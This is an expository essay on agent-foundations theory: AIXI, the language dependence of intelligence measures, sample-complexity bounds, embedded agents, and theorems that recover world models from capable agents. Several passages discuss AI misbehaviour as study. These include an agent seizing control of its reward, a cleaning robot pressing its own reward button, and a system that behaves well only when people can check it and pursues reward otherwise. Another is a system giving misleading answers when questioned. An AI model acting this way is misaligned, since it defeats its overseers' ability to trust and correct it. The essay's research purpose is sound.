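The usual defence is that changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant number of bits. This defence works fairly well for prediction. The upper bound on the number of mistakes the universal prior makes on a computable sequence is proportional to the length of the sequence's shortest program, so a worse language raises the bound by a fixed amount. An extra 1,000 mistakes would be only 0.1 per cent of a million predictions.

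A predictor recovers because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas AIXI sees only the consequences of its own actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but not those of actions it never takes.

The defence fails for Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure Υ for a simpler reason. Υ is a single number between 0 and 1, so there is no growing total in which a constant becomes negligible. If a change of language can lengthen programs by up to *c* bits, it can divide each environment's weight by up to 2<sup>*c*</sup>, and the most we can conclude about a policy's new score Υ′ from its old one is

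$$\Upsilon'(\pi)\ge 2^{-c}\,\Upsilon(\pi)$$

With *c* = 10, a score of 0.9 in one language guarantees only about 0.0009 in the other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists this dependence on the language as a major limitation of Υ, because a theorem limits the same dependence for Kolmogorov complexity but there is no useful equivalent for Υ.

Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible Υ in some language. They also proved that an AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum when the examiner uses another.

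These bad languages don't have to be very different from ordinary ones. If ε is one in a thousand, a machine that implements the dogmatic prior can run any ordinary program with about ten extra bits. Translating in the other direction also takes few extra bits if π and ε are simple.

### Looking for a natural language

In practice, designers would not choose a language that threatens the agent with hell. Someone in the forum discussion suggested that an ordinary language such as C++, with nothing odd added, should avoid the problem, but admitted that nobody knows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a single "Schelling point" machine, one that is an obvious common choice. People could still write in whatever language they prefer, using an interpreter for the common machine, and the hidden constants would stay small.

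Attempts to derive the right machine from mathematics have been less successful. Markus Müller imagined moving at random between universal machines, with a higher chance of moving to machines that the current one can simulate with a short program. Stable long-run frequencies could have served as weights for the machines, but Müller found that none exist. Designers could instead require a machine to have short translations to and from a reference machine, but they would still have to choose the reference machine.

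*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) spreads belief over all universal machines and uses a dataset to shift it towards those that predict well. The average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. But Young proved that any such mixture is equivalent to the prior of some single universal machine, so the starting weights are as arbitrary as the choice of one machine. The convergence result is about prediction, so it doesn't help an agent that avoids collecting the relevant data because it expects a bad outcome.

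Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that a case for a natural machine is a case for particular assumptions about the world. He adds a dilemma that he credits to Sven Neth. Defenders of the universal prior can't rely both on the claim that a computer can approximate it and on the claim that its different versions agree in the limit, because two computable approximations may never agree. Each approximation also fails on some computable sequence, such as the one in which the next bit is always the one to which it gives the lower probability.

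Another participant in the forum discussion preferred to correct a bad prior through experience. Operators would override the agent during a learning phase and make it try many actions, so that it found out it wasn't in hell. A critic asked how the operators would know when to stop. The agent might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no safe amount of practice would remove this belief.

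The critic concluded that how much an agent should explore depends on its prior. If an experiment would distinguish two theories of physics but destroy the universe if one of them is true, whether the agent should run it depends on how probable it considers that theory. So an agent can't avoid choosing a prior by following a fixed rule for exploration.

Theorists can also prove results that hold in every language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. It then proves that, for any machine, the prior includes universes in which the agent and its environment share as much structure as one likes. This result avoids the objection about language, but it describes only what the agent considers possible and doesn't show how well the agent will act.

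### Guarantees that begin too late

An asymptotic guarantee limits only what an agent does eventually, so it is compatible with any behaviour before then. Suppose an agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate and is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. A second agent could act at random for a trillion turns and then run a fresh copy of the first. What remains of the environment after those turns is also computable, so the second agent would have the same guarantee.

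Even guarantees that hold only in the limit are hard to get. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that no agent in their setting achieves strong asymptotic optimality. They also proved that an agent can achieve a weak version for some ways of discounting reward, but that this agent isn't computable. Kosoy similarly complains that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, has purely asymptotic guarantees with no especially useful rates. She expects it to learn astronomically slowly.

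The obvious remedy is to prove a bound with a number in it. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that knows its environment is one of *N* possibilities, which can be of any kind. The agent looks for the policy whose expected reward differs most between two environments it still thinks plausible. If the difference is large, it tries the policy for a while, and it drops an environment once the rewards have strayed too far from what that environment predicted. If the difference is small, it can safely exploit what it knows, because every plausible environment gives nearly the same answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of turns in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than ε is at most

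$$\tilde O\left(\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each turn of delay. The notation omits a constant, given in the paper, that includes a factor of 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. In the easiest case of only two environments, with γ = 0.9, a permitted shortfall of 10 per cent of the maximum, and 95 per cent confidence, the full bound is roughly two trillion turns. At one decision per second, the agent could perform badly for about 60,000 years without violating the bound.

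Much of that may be due to a loose proof, and with two environments the agent would probably do far better than the bound. Growth with *N* is a more serious problem, because Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the upper one apart from logarithmic factors. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and if each were a possible environment, the upper bound would exceed 10<sup>19</sup> turns. For infinite classes, they need compactness, which means that for any given accuracy, a finite number of environments can approximate all the others. Without it, there is in general no finite bound.

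Real environments may be easier than the worst class of *N*. Kosoy points out that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet people can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents satisfy some guarantee that theorists haven't yet found.

A finite bound also doesn't make an agent safe. Like asymptotic optimality, it permits traps, so one of the bad turns could be fatal.

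### Safety by doing nothing

When inaction is safe, a theorem that only limits harm can't distinguish a successful design from a switched-off machine. Inaction isn't always safe, though, since an AI that stops steering a moving car may kill someone.

The usual reply is to prove a second theorem about usefulness. Both theorems have to apply to the same agent with the same settings. Otherwise, a designer might have one version that is safe and another that is useful, but no version that is both. The cautious imitator in the previous section meets this requirement. If it asked its demonstrator about every decision, it would be exactly as safe as the demonstrator but would save no work. Its safety is worth having because there is a limit on how often it asks.

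Cohen and Hutter likewise pair the safety theorem for their pessimistic agent with a proof that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. This standard is only as high as the mentor's performance, so an agent whose mentor does nothing can meet it by doing nothing.

### What a proof does with doubt

A guarantee that passes all these checks still depends on assumptions. Kosoy considers it an advantage that a proof leaves only its assumptions open to doubt. An informal argument for safety, by contrast, may have ten steps, any of which could be wrong or rely on an unstated assumption.

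Her cryptography example, a birthday used as a password, shows how much can depend on one assumption. A password of eight random letters and digits has about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities, so an attacker who tries one per second needs about seven million years to try them all. If the user picks a birthday instead, the attacker needs about ten hours to try the roughly 36,500 dates in a century.

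The example also shows that an assumption is useful when people can check it without already knowing the conclusion. An engineer can check how people choose passwords, or issue random ones, without knowing whether anyone will break in. Some assumptions in alignment proofs are much harder to check. For example, anyone who could verify that a mentor never does anything dangerous in any situation would already have solved much of the problem. Kosoy expects that checking the assumptions may require physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology as well as computer science.

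### A short test

Five questions help to distinguish an informative guarantee from an empty one:

1. Which policies does it rule out?
2. How much does it change if the designers use another programming language?
3. What limit does it set on the first million decisions?
4. Would an agent that does nothing satisfy it?
5. Can people check its assumptions without already knowing that the system is safe?

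Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem limits the probability that their agent ever causes an unprecedented event *X* by itself to (1 − β)/*w<sub>X</sub>*, where β is the agent's cut-off and *w<sub>X</sub>* is the starting probability of a world that matches the real one until *X* happens and gives no reward afterwards. If this limit is less than 1, then unlike Pareto optimality, the theorem rules out many policies, such as pressing an untried button on the first turn when that is certain to cause *X*.

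The limit does depend on the language, but designers can compensate. A language that makes the program for this world ten bits longer divides *w<sub>X</sub>* by about a thousand, and designers can restore the limit by making 1 − β a thousand times smaller. Υ has no such adjustment. A dogmatic prior is also less damaging here, because the mentor doesn't share the agent's expectation of disaster. Whenever the mentor departs from the favoured policy and nothing terrible happens, the agent learns that the threat was false.

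The bound covers the agent's whole life, but the usefulness theorem applies only as time goes to infinity. An agent that let its mentor make every decision for a trillion turns could satisfy both theorems. An agent that did nothing forever would fail the usefulness theorem if the mentor earns any reward, but the two theorems together don't ensure that an agent is useful within a human lifetime.

Suppose it takes 100 extra bits to describe *X* and what follows it. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent then requires 1 − β to be below about 10<sup>−32</sup>, even if the agent has watched its mentor for so long that it is almost sure which world it is in. With that cut-off, the agent would keep taking extremely improbable worlds into account and would probably need its mentor for a very long time.

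Designers can choose to cover every event that takes up to 100 bits to describe and set β accordingly. But they have to assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world, which is plausible if the hypotheses cover all computable worlds but not if they are limited to a list that a computer could process. They also have to trust the mentor in unfamiliar situations.

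## Whether idealised agents resemble the systems being built

A guarantee that is informative about an idealised agent can still be useless to developers whose system works differently. P5 is the premise that a theory broad enough to cover unforeseen situations must be a theory of maximally general agents. Its critics would rather study existing agents, and their main evidence is that language models look very unlike the agents in most of the theory.

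### One network instead of two parts

One critic lists three assumptions that agent foundations researchers made before language models appeared. The first was that a system's world model would be separable from its decision process, so that either could be combined with a different version of the other. The second was that the decision process would be much shorter to describe than the world model, and that people could understand it. The third was that more powerful systems would come closer to an optimal decision theory that researchers could write down.

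In AIXI's formula, the sum over programs is the world model, and the alternating maxima and sums are the decision process. A designer could replace the universal prior without changing the rest of the formula. The decision process takes up part of one line, while the world model covers every computable environment.

A language model has no such division. The same numbers in its network store facts about the world and determine what the model does next, so nobody can remove the reasoning and attach it to another body of knowledge. The network also has to learn concepts that a theorist would put in by hand, such as "hypothesis" and "causality", and it stores them as messily as everything else. According to the critic, a model's decisions become harder to understand as it grows, and don't come to follow a simple theory.

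This is strong evidence about the internals of language models but weaker evidence about their behaviour, since two systems with very different internals can follow the same policy. A system can also have all the parts even if they are mixed together. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers systems that learn a world model and a policy jointly, and treats language models as implicit world models. Whether larger models make more nearly optimal decisions has to be measured, because a system's choices can improve while its internals become harder to interpret.

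One defender of agent foundations had expected language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from the universal prior, and reported that they apparently do. This suggests that language models resemble the part of AIXI that predicts. Most of the safety worries are about the part that plans, which the experiment didn't involve.

### Theory without experiments

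Altair sees no role for experiments in his own work because he thinks researchers lack understanding, not data. In his view, they already know how computers and learning algorithms work but not what will follow from this, such as the way many powerful systems would come to seek the same means, like resources, whatever their goals. He takes the theory of computation as his model. In *Agent foundations*, he doubts that Alan Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper on computability, and notes that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

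The critic who wrote the longest reply considers this example unrepresentative. Computation may be unusual in having a tidy definition, and people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Plenty of short, elegant rules don't describe our world, and it took observation to find the ones that do. On this view, a theorem about a toy model gives an unearned appearance of rigour, because the proof can be flawless even if the model leaves out what matters. The critic gives the example of a polynomial-time algorithm, which sounds practical but has constants too large for anyone to use it. A similar example from agent theory is the bound of two trillion turns for an agent choosing between two environments.

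Another participant replied that thought alone had produced many basic scientific concepts, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The participant added that most experiments also fail to produce anything useful, so a low success rate is no reason to abandon an approach. The critic answered that the successful ideas survived because scientists compared them with observations and discarded the mistaken versions.

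The Go program KataGo turned out to be easier to exploit than the theory of idealised self-play suggested. Researchers discovered this by training programs to attack it.

Altair thinks other researchers can usefully experiment on today's models because they are asking different questions from his. But researchers may also be able to partly answer some of his questions by studying today's models. The critic wants to know which aspects of humans and current AI systems a theory of agents describes well or badly, and experimenters could start studying that now.

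### Does training lead towards AIXI?

In reply to the complaint that nobody is building AIXI, AIXI Labs says it expects agents that keep learning from reward over long periods to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The lab concedes that it still has to make this claim rigorous, and that it doesn't know what path the agents would follow or how close to AIXI they would get.

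A commenter on the lab's announcement pointed out that the claim could mean either that theorists can define *some* sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, or that the systems companies train by popular methods form such a sequence. The commenter finds the first reading plausible, and Leike and Hutter came close to proving it when they showed that a slightly relaxed AIXI is limit-computable. But nobody is training a sequence of agents that approximates AIXI in this way, and the commenter sees little reason to believe the second reading.

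The commenter's objection is that AIXI and advanced AI systems solve different problems. AIXI maximises the total of its rewards, wherever they come from. Developers use reward as a signal of what they want, and the commenter thinks an assistance game describes this better. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, and the AI has to infer it from what the person does. Write θ for what the person wants and *u*<sub>θ</sub>(*h*) for how well the whole history *h* satisfies it. Then

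$$\text{reward maximiser: }\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad\text{assistant: }\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[u_\theta(h)\big]$$

Suppose a cleaning robot can either tidy a room, after which its owner presses a reward button 90 per cent of the time, or press the button itself. A reward maximiser expects a reward of 0.9 from tidying and 1 from pressing, so it presses the button. An assistant tries to do what its owner wants, and pressing the button itself gives it no evidence of what that is. If it is 95 per cent sure that the owner wants a tidy room, and tidying is worth 1 if so, it expects a value of 0.95 from tidying and 0 from pressing.

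The distinction hardly matters for a program that plays computer games and is too weak to cheat, because its developers do want it to maximise the score. The commenter accepts that a powerful reward maximiser would interfere with its reward, but finds this unsurprising, since its designers gave it a problem in which the reward never had to convey any information.

According to the commenter, developers have settled on a fairly good, though imperfect, way to signal what they want. They train a model on a large body of text, then reward it over short episodes through a relatively secure channel. People can judge short episodes fairly easily, and the shared text may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. The commenter expects developers to extend these methods only in ways that still convey what they want.

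This assumes that developers would notice if the signal stopped working. A system that did what people wanted whenever they could check, and pursued reward when they couldn't, would look just as useful. The commenter is open to this possibility and would like to see a sequence of agents that play harder and harder assistance games well, until one ignores the signal as AIXI would. Such a sequence would let theorists analyse Soares's sharp left turn.

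The lab does not hope that its prediction comes true. One of its members said the lab would not recommend training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it. The lab's safety methods for variants of AIXI would be useful even if language models never came to resemble AIXI, provided the methods also worked on language models.

### Models and blueprints

Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs thinks much of the disagreement comes from confusing two uses of theory. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, he distinguishes researchers who hope to implement their theory as a working program from those who use it to predict how other people's systems will behave. He believes Kosoy wants to implement her theory, while he usually wants a model. A model doesn't have to be the correct theory of agency as long as it is accurate where he relies on it. He considers AIXI a roughly appropriate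 model of an agent much cleverer than anything it deals with, because AIXI is uncertain about the world but has unlimited computing power.

Wyeth points out that AIXI plans to maximise reward, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses reward to train a system and then runs whatever behaviour it has learned. He therefore agrees with the critic of the convergence claim that idealised agents differ from the systems being built. He thinks one advantage of a formal model is that it makes such assumptions explicit.

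Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict that an alignment plan will fail, but much less so using them to predict success. Researchers need to find only one way for a plan to go wrong to show that it can fail. To conclude that it will work, they need a model that stays accurate as the system becomes vastly more intelligent, and a powerful optimiser may exploit whatever the model leaves out. Wyeth likes AIXI partly because it already represents the limit of intelligence, though it omits the process by which a real system would get there. The theory of self-play is a case where an idealised model was falsely reassuring.

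Predictions of failure also depend on how closely real systems resemble idealised agents. The argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward applies to a language model only if the model also chooses actions for the reward they will bring. Turner argues that designers can avoid building agents that search for the highest score. AIXI is most useful as a counterexample to general claims, such as that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to share human values, but it would not refute a claim about one particular trained network.

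Wyeth admits that he made poor predictions about the limits of language models. His errors show that an expert in the theory of AIXI can misjudge the systems people are building, so predictions about those systems based on an analogy with AIXI need testing. The errors don't refute anything he has proved about AIXI itself.

A commenter on Wyeth's post saw a spectrum instead of two separate uses, and described four points along it:

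1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in their AI, and can even verify the code itself.
2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an impractical algorithm that is conceptually very close to their code, with good arguments that the differences don't affect safety.
3. An ideal algorithm inspires the real one, but heuristics do much of the work. The commenter's example is DQN, a system that uses a neural network in place of the table of values in ordinary Q-learning.
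4. The ideal is infeasible and has little direct resemblance to the real system, as with AIXI, but there is still some reason to expect them to share properties.

The chess engine with a checked list of legal moves has a guarantee at the strong end of this spectrum. A version of Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator built from several language models would be somewhere near DQN. The commenter wants safety work to get as close to the actual code as possible. Analogies with ideal agents are still useful as a backup plan, for demonstrating threats, and for checking whether a theory is heading in the right direction. The commenter adds that it matters how much evidence supports the formal statements and how far people can test their assumptions, so a well-tested conjecture about real code could be worth more to a developer than a proof about AIXI.

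Another participant thought it unrealistic to expect anything better than inspiration or analogy. The commenter disagreed and suggested ways to include heuristics without giving up proofs. For example, a heuristic could attach a formal certificate to each suggestion for a simpler program to check. Designers could also try to prove that the whole system is never worse than doing nothing, whatever the heuristic suggests. Both ideas resemble the judge that replaces rejected outputs with a prepared answer, and both require a specification that somebody can write down.

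People also disagree about whether the earlier theorists meant to build anything. Wyeth wrote that MIRI had intended to build agents based on Bayesian decision theory, whose workings people could understand. Another commenter said this was wrong, and that MIRI had aimed to find out what its researchers didn't understand, with safe AI as a possible result much later. In this account, the researchers gave up largely because progress was slow and language models were advancing too quickly for them to build a reliable alternative in time. If so, the programme ended more for lack of time than because of any discovery that ideal agents were irrelevant.

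### An agent inside its own world

Real AI systems are embedded in the world. Their weights are stored on computers, where someone could damage or copy them, and developers can change them by retraining. AIXI has no way to represent any of this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI adapts its actions to what it observes, but assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

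The most obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. The programs in ordinary AIXI take actions as input and don't predict them. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole record of actions, observations and rewards. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

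Joint AIXI's choices affect its beliefs in a strange way. If *ν<sub>i</sub>* is a hypothesis with starting weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, *h* is the history and *a* is an action the agent is considering, the weight of the hypothesis becomes

$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it assigned a high probability to the agent choosing *a*. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of going left, and going left earns 1. Under the second, the chance is 10 per cent and going left earns nothing. Ordinary AIXI values going left at 0.5. Joint AIXI values it at 0.9, because it treats going left as evidence for the first hypothesis. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

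Wyeth and Hutter then consider a simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. As the sequence grows, the probability it assigns to every reward matching shrinks to zero.

Ordinary AIXI can't fail like this. If the true environment has a starting weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, the probability AIXI assigns to the whole run of rewards never falls below that weight. Since 0.9<sup>66</sup> is less than 2<sup>−10</sup>, AIXI can assign a probability of 0.9 or lower to the correct reward on at most 65 turns.

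Joint AIXI's failure can be partly fixed. Its probabilities for what comes next, like ordinary AIXI's, can add up to less than 1. If designers rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether a similar result holds for random environments, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

The proof of failure also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. The theorem shows that the obvious repair loses a guarantee that AIXI had, but not that the repaired agent would act badly.

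Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers designed in 2015. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains the agent. A computer could in principle approximate the agent better and better over time. But the model still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would deal with improving itself.

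Other designs make the agent more fully part of its world. In the most extreme one, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. This model appears to include every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions can be a useful theory of intelligence. Critics are therefore right that AIXI ignores its own physical existence, and theorists can partly correct this, but the resulting agents are still idealised.

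### Causes that a robust agent must know

Researchers can also assume that an agent performs well under a range of conditions, whatever its design, and then prove what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) asked in *Robust agents learn causal world models* whether an agent must understand causes to cope with changes in its environment.

Suppose a shopkeeper knows that a low barometer reading usually comes with rain. He can't tell from past records alone whether low readings cause rain or the weather causes both. Then someone turns the needle to "low" and tells him. If he thinks that readings cause rain, he will put umbrellas on display and lose money. If he keeps making good decisions after changes like this, his decisions show that he knows what causes what.

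They can also reveal probabilities. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, and displaying umbrellas earns the shopkeeper 1 on a wet day and loses him 1 on a dry one. He should display them when the chance of rain is above one half. If somebody makes it rain with probability *q*, the total chance of rain is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2, which reaches one half at *q* = 0.375. An observer who sees the shopkeeper change his decision at that point can calculate that the chance of rain without intervention is 20 per cent.

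Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. They assume that an agent has low regret after every change in a large set, which includes fixing or shifting any variable and random mixtures of such changes. An observer who knows the agent's policies can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. If *P* is the true probability of a variable's value given its direct causes, and *P*′ is the reconstructed one,

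$$|P'(v_i\mid\text{causes of }v_i)-P(v_i\mid\text{causes of }v_i)|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

where δ is the limit on regret. The error γ is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With a permitted regret of 0.1, the shopkeeper could change his decision anywhere between *q* = 0.31 and *q* = 0.44, and the observer's estimate of the chance of rain could be anything from 11 to 27 per cent. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret after such changes.

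The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet its conditions, except in finely tuned coincidences. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the decision must not affect the variables that determine success. The shopkeeper meets the second condition because displaying umbrellas doesn't change the weather. A program that labels pictures also meets it, but an agent that moves objects or persuades people does not. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan removed the second condition in 2025 for some problems with a sequence of decisions.

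Low regret under changed conditions is close to what the robustness argument requires. But the theorem covers changes to known variables. Richens and Everitt say that the interventions they use don't naturally describe a change in the set of variables itself, which is what happens when an agent discovers that its goal refers to things that don't exist.

### World models in agents that reach many goals

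*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. This setup includes agents whose actions affect the world. The agent takes a goal as input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and chooses actions to achieve it. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence of subgoals. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

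The method recovers an agent's world model by offering it a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens 30 per cent of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button first and then have the door open on at most *k* of 100 pushes, or to press a blue button first and then have it open on more than *k*. A good agent chooses the more likely option, which is blue when *k* is 29 (about 54 per cent) and red when *k* is 30 (about 55 per cent). An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time, without looking inside the robot or asking it about the door.

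Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| True probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.020 |
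| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.005 |

Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as the best possible agent must encode accurate information about common events if it can pursue long enough goals. This partly answers the point about language models, because a network that mixes its world model with its decision process must still contain the information in a world model if it is competent over this range of goals. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

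The result is much weaker for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is about five times the probability, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. For a one-in-a-million event and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound guarantees an error no larger than the probability only if the goals have more than two million steps. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and know almost nothing about the rare failures that concern people who accept P3.

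A second theorem covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. Agents need a world model to pursue goals that take several steps.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Critics of agent foundations ask for this sort of experiment, though the environment was tiny and artificial.

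In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues reply that the 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy. Calling this policy a "model" is an interpretation. Their own theorem goes further by recovering the environment's actual probabilities.

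### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 theorem applies to deterministic agents, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. The robot with two buttons illustrates why this limit makes sense. If it chose red or blue by tossing a coin, it would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals that involve 1,000 pushes, the new bound limits the error to about 0.02.

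Cifuentes also assumes a less general agent. A list of every exact sequence that satisfies the goal with 100 pushes would have about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> alternatives, one for each way the door can open on exactly 30 pushes. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The paper also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

All these methods depend on giving the agent different goals or telling it how its environment has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies an agent that sees only its own history, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory. This is closer to an assistant that must work out its task from a conversation. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the search for such results, which it calls "selection theorems". It cites a paper by Altair, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino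 on world models in agents that maximise reward optimally, so Altair, who saw no use for experiments, is working on a closely related problem.

### What follows for safety and for P5

Richens and colleagues hope people could extract a world model from a capable system and use it to check the system's plans. The model would become more accurate as the system got better at long tasks, which is when supervisors would need it most. If one instead assumes that the agent acts competently by its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. In principle, this could reveal that the agent has a false belief about its situation. But a system that understood why it was being questioned could give misleading answers, and researchers still need methods that work outside small environments.

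A world model also doesn't reveal what an agent wants. In these experiments, the person asking the questions supplies the goal, and the same world model works equally well for every goal. The theorems therefore support one half of Soares's argument about feedback, by showing that competence at many tasks forces very different agents towards the same facts about the world. They don't show that it also gives those agents the same values.

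These theorems matter for P5 because they apply to any design that performs well enough, including a trained neural network. The 2025 theorem requires competence at many goals in a single environment, which is far less than competence in every computable environment. Researchers therefore don't need to study maximally general agents to prove things about agents whose design they don't know. They could use AIXI to form conjectures, then run experiments on trained systems to see whether those conjectures carry over.

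AIXI Labs could object that these theorems leave out the hardest part of the problem. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so their environments contain no traps. Cifuentes drops two of their other assumptions but keeps this one. An agent could meet the conditions of both theorems without having to recognise an irreversible mistake.
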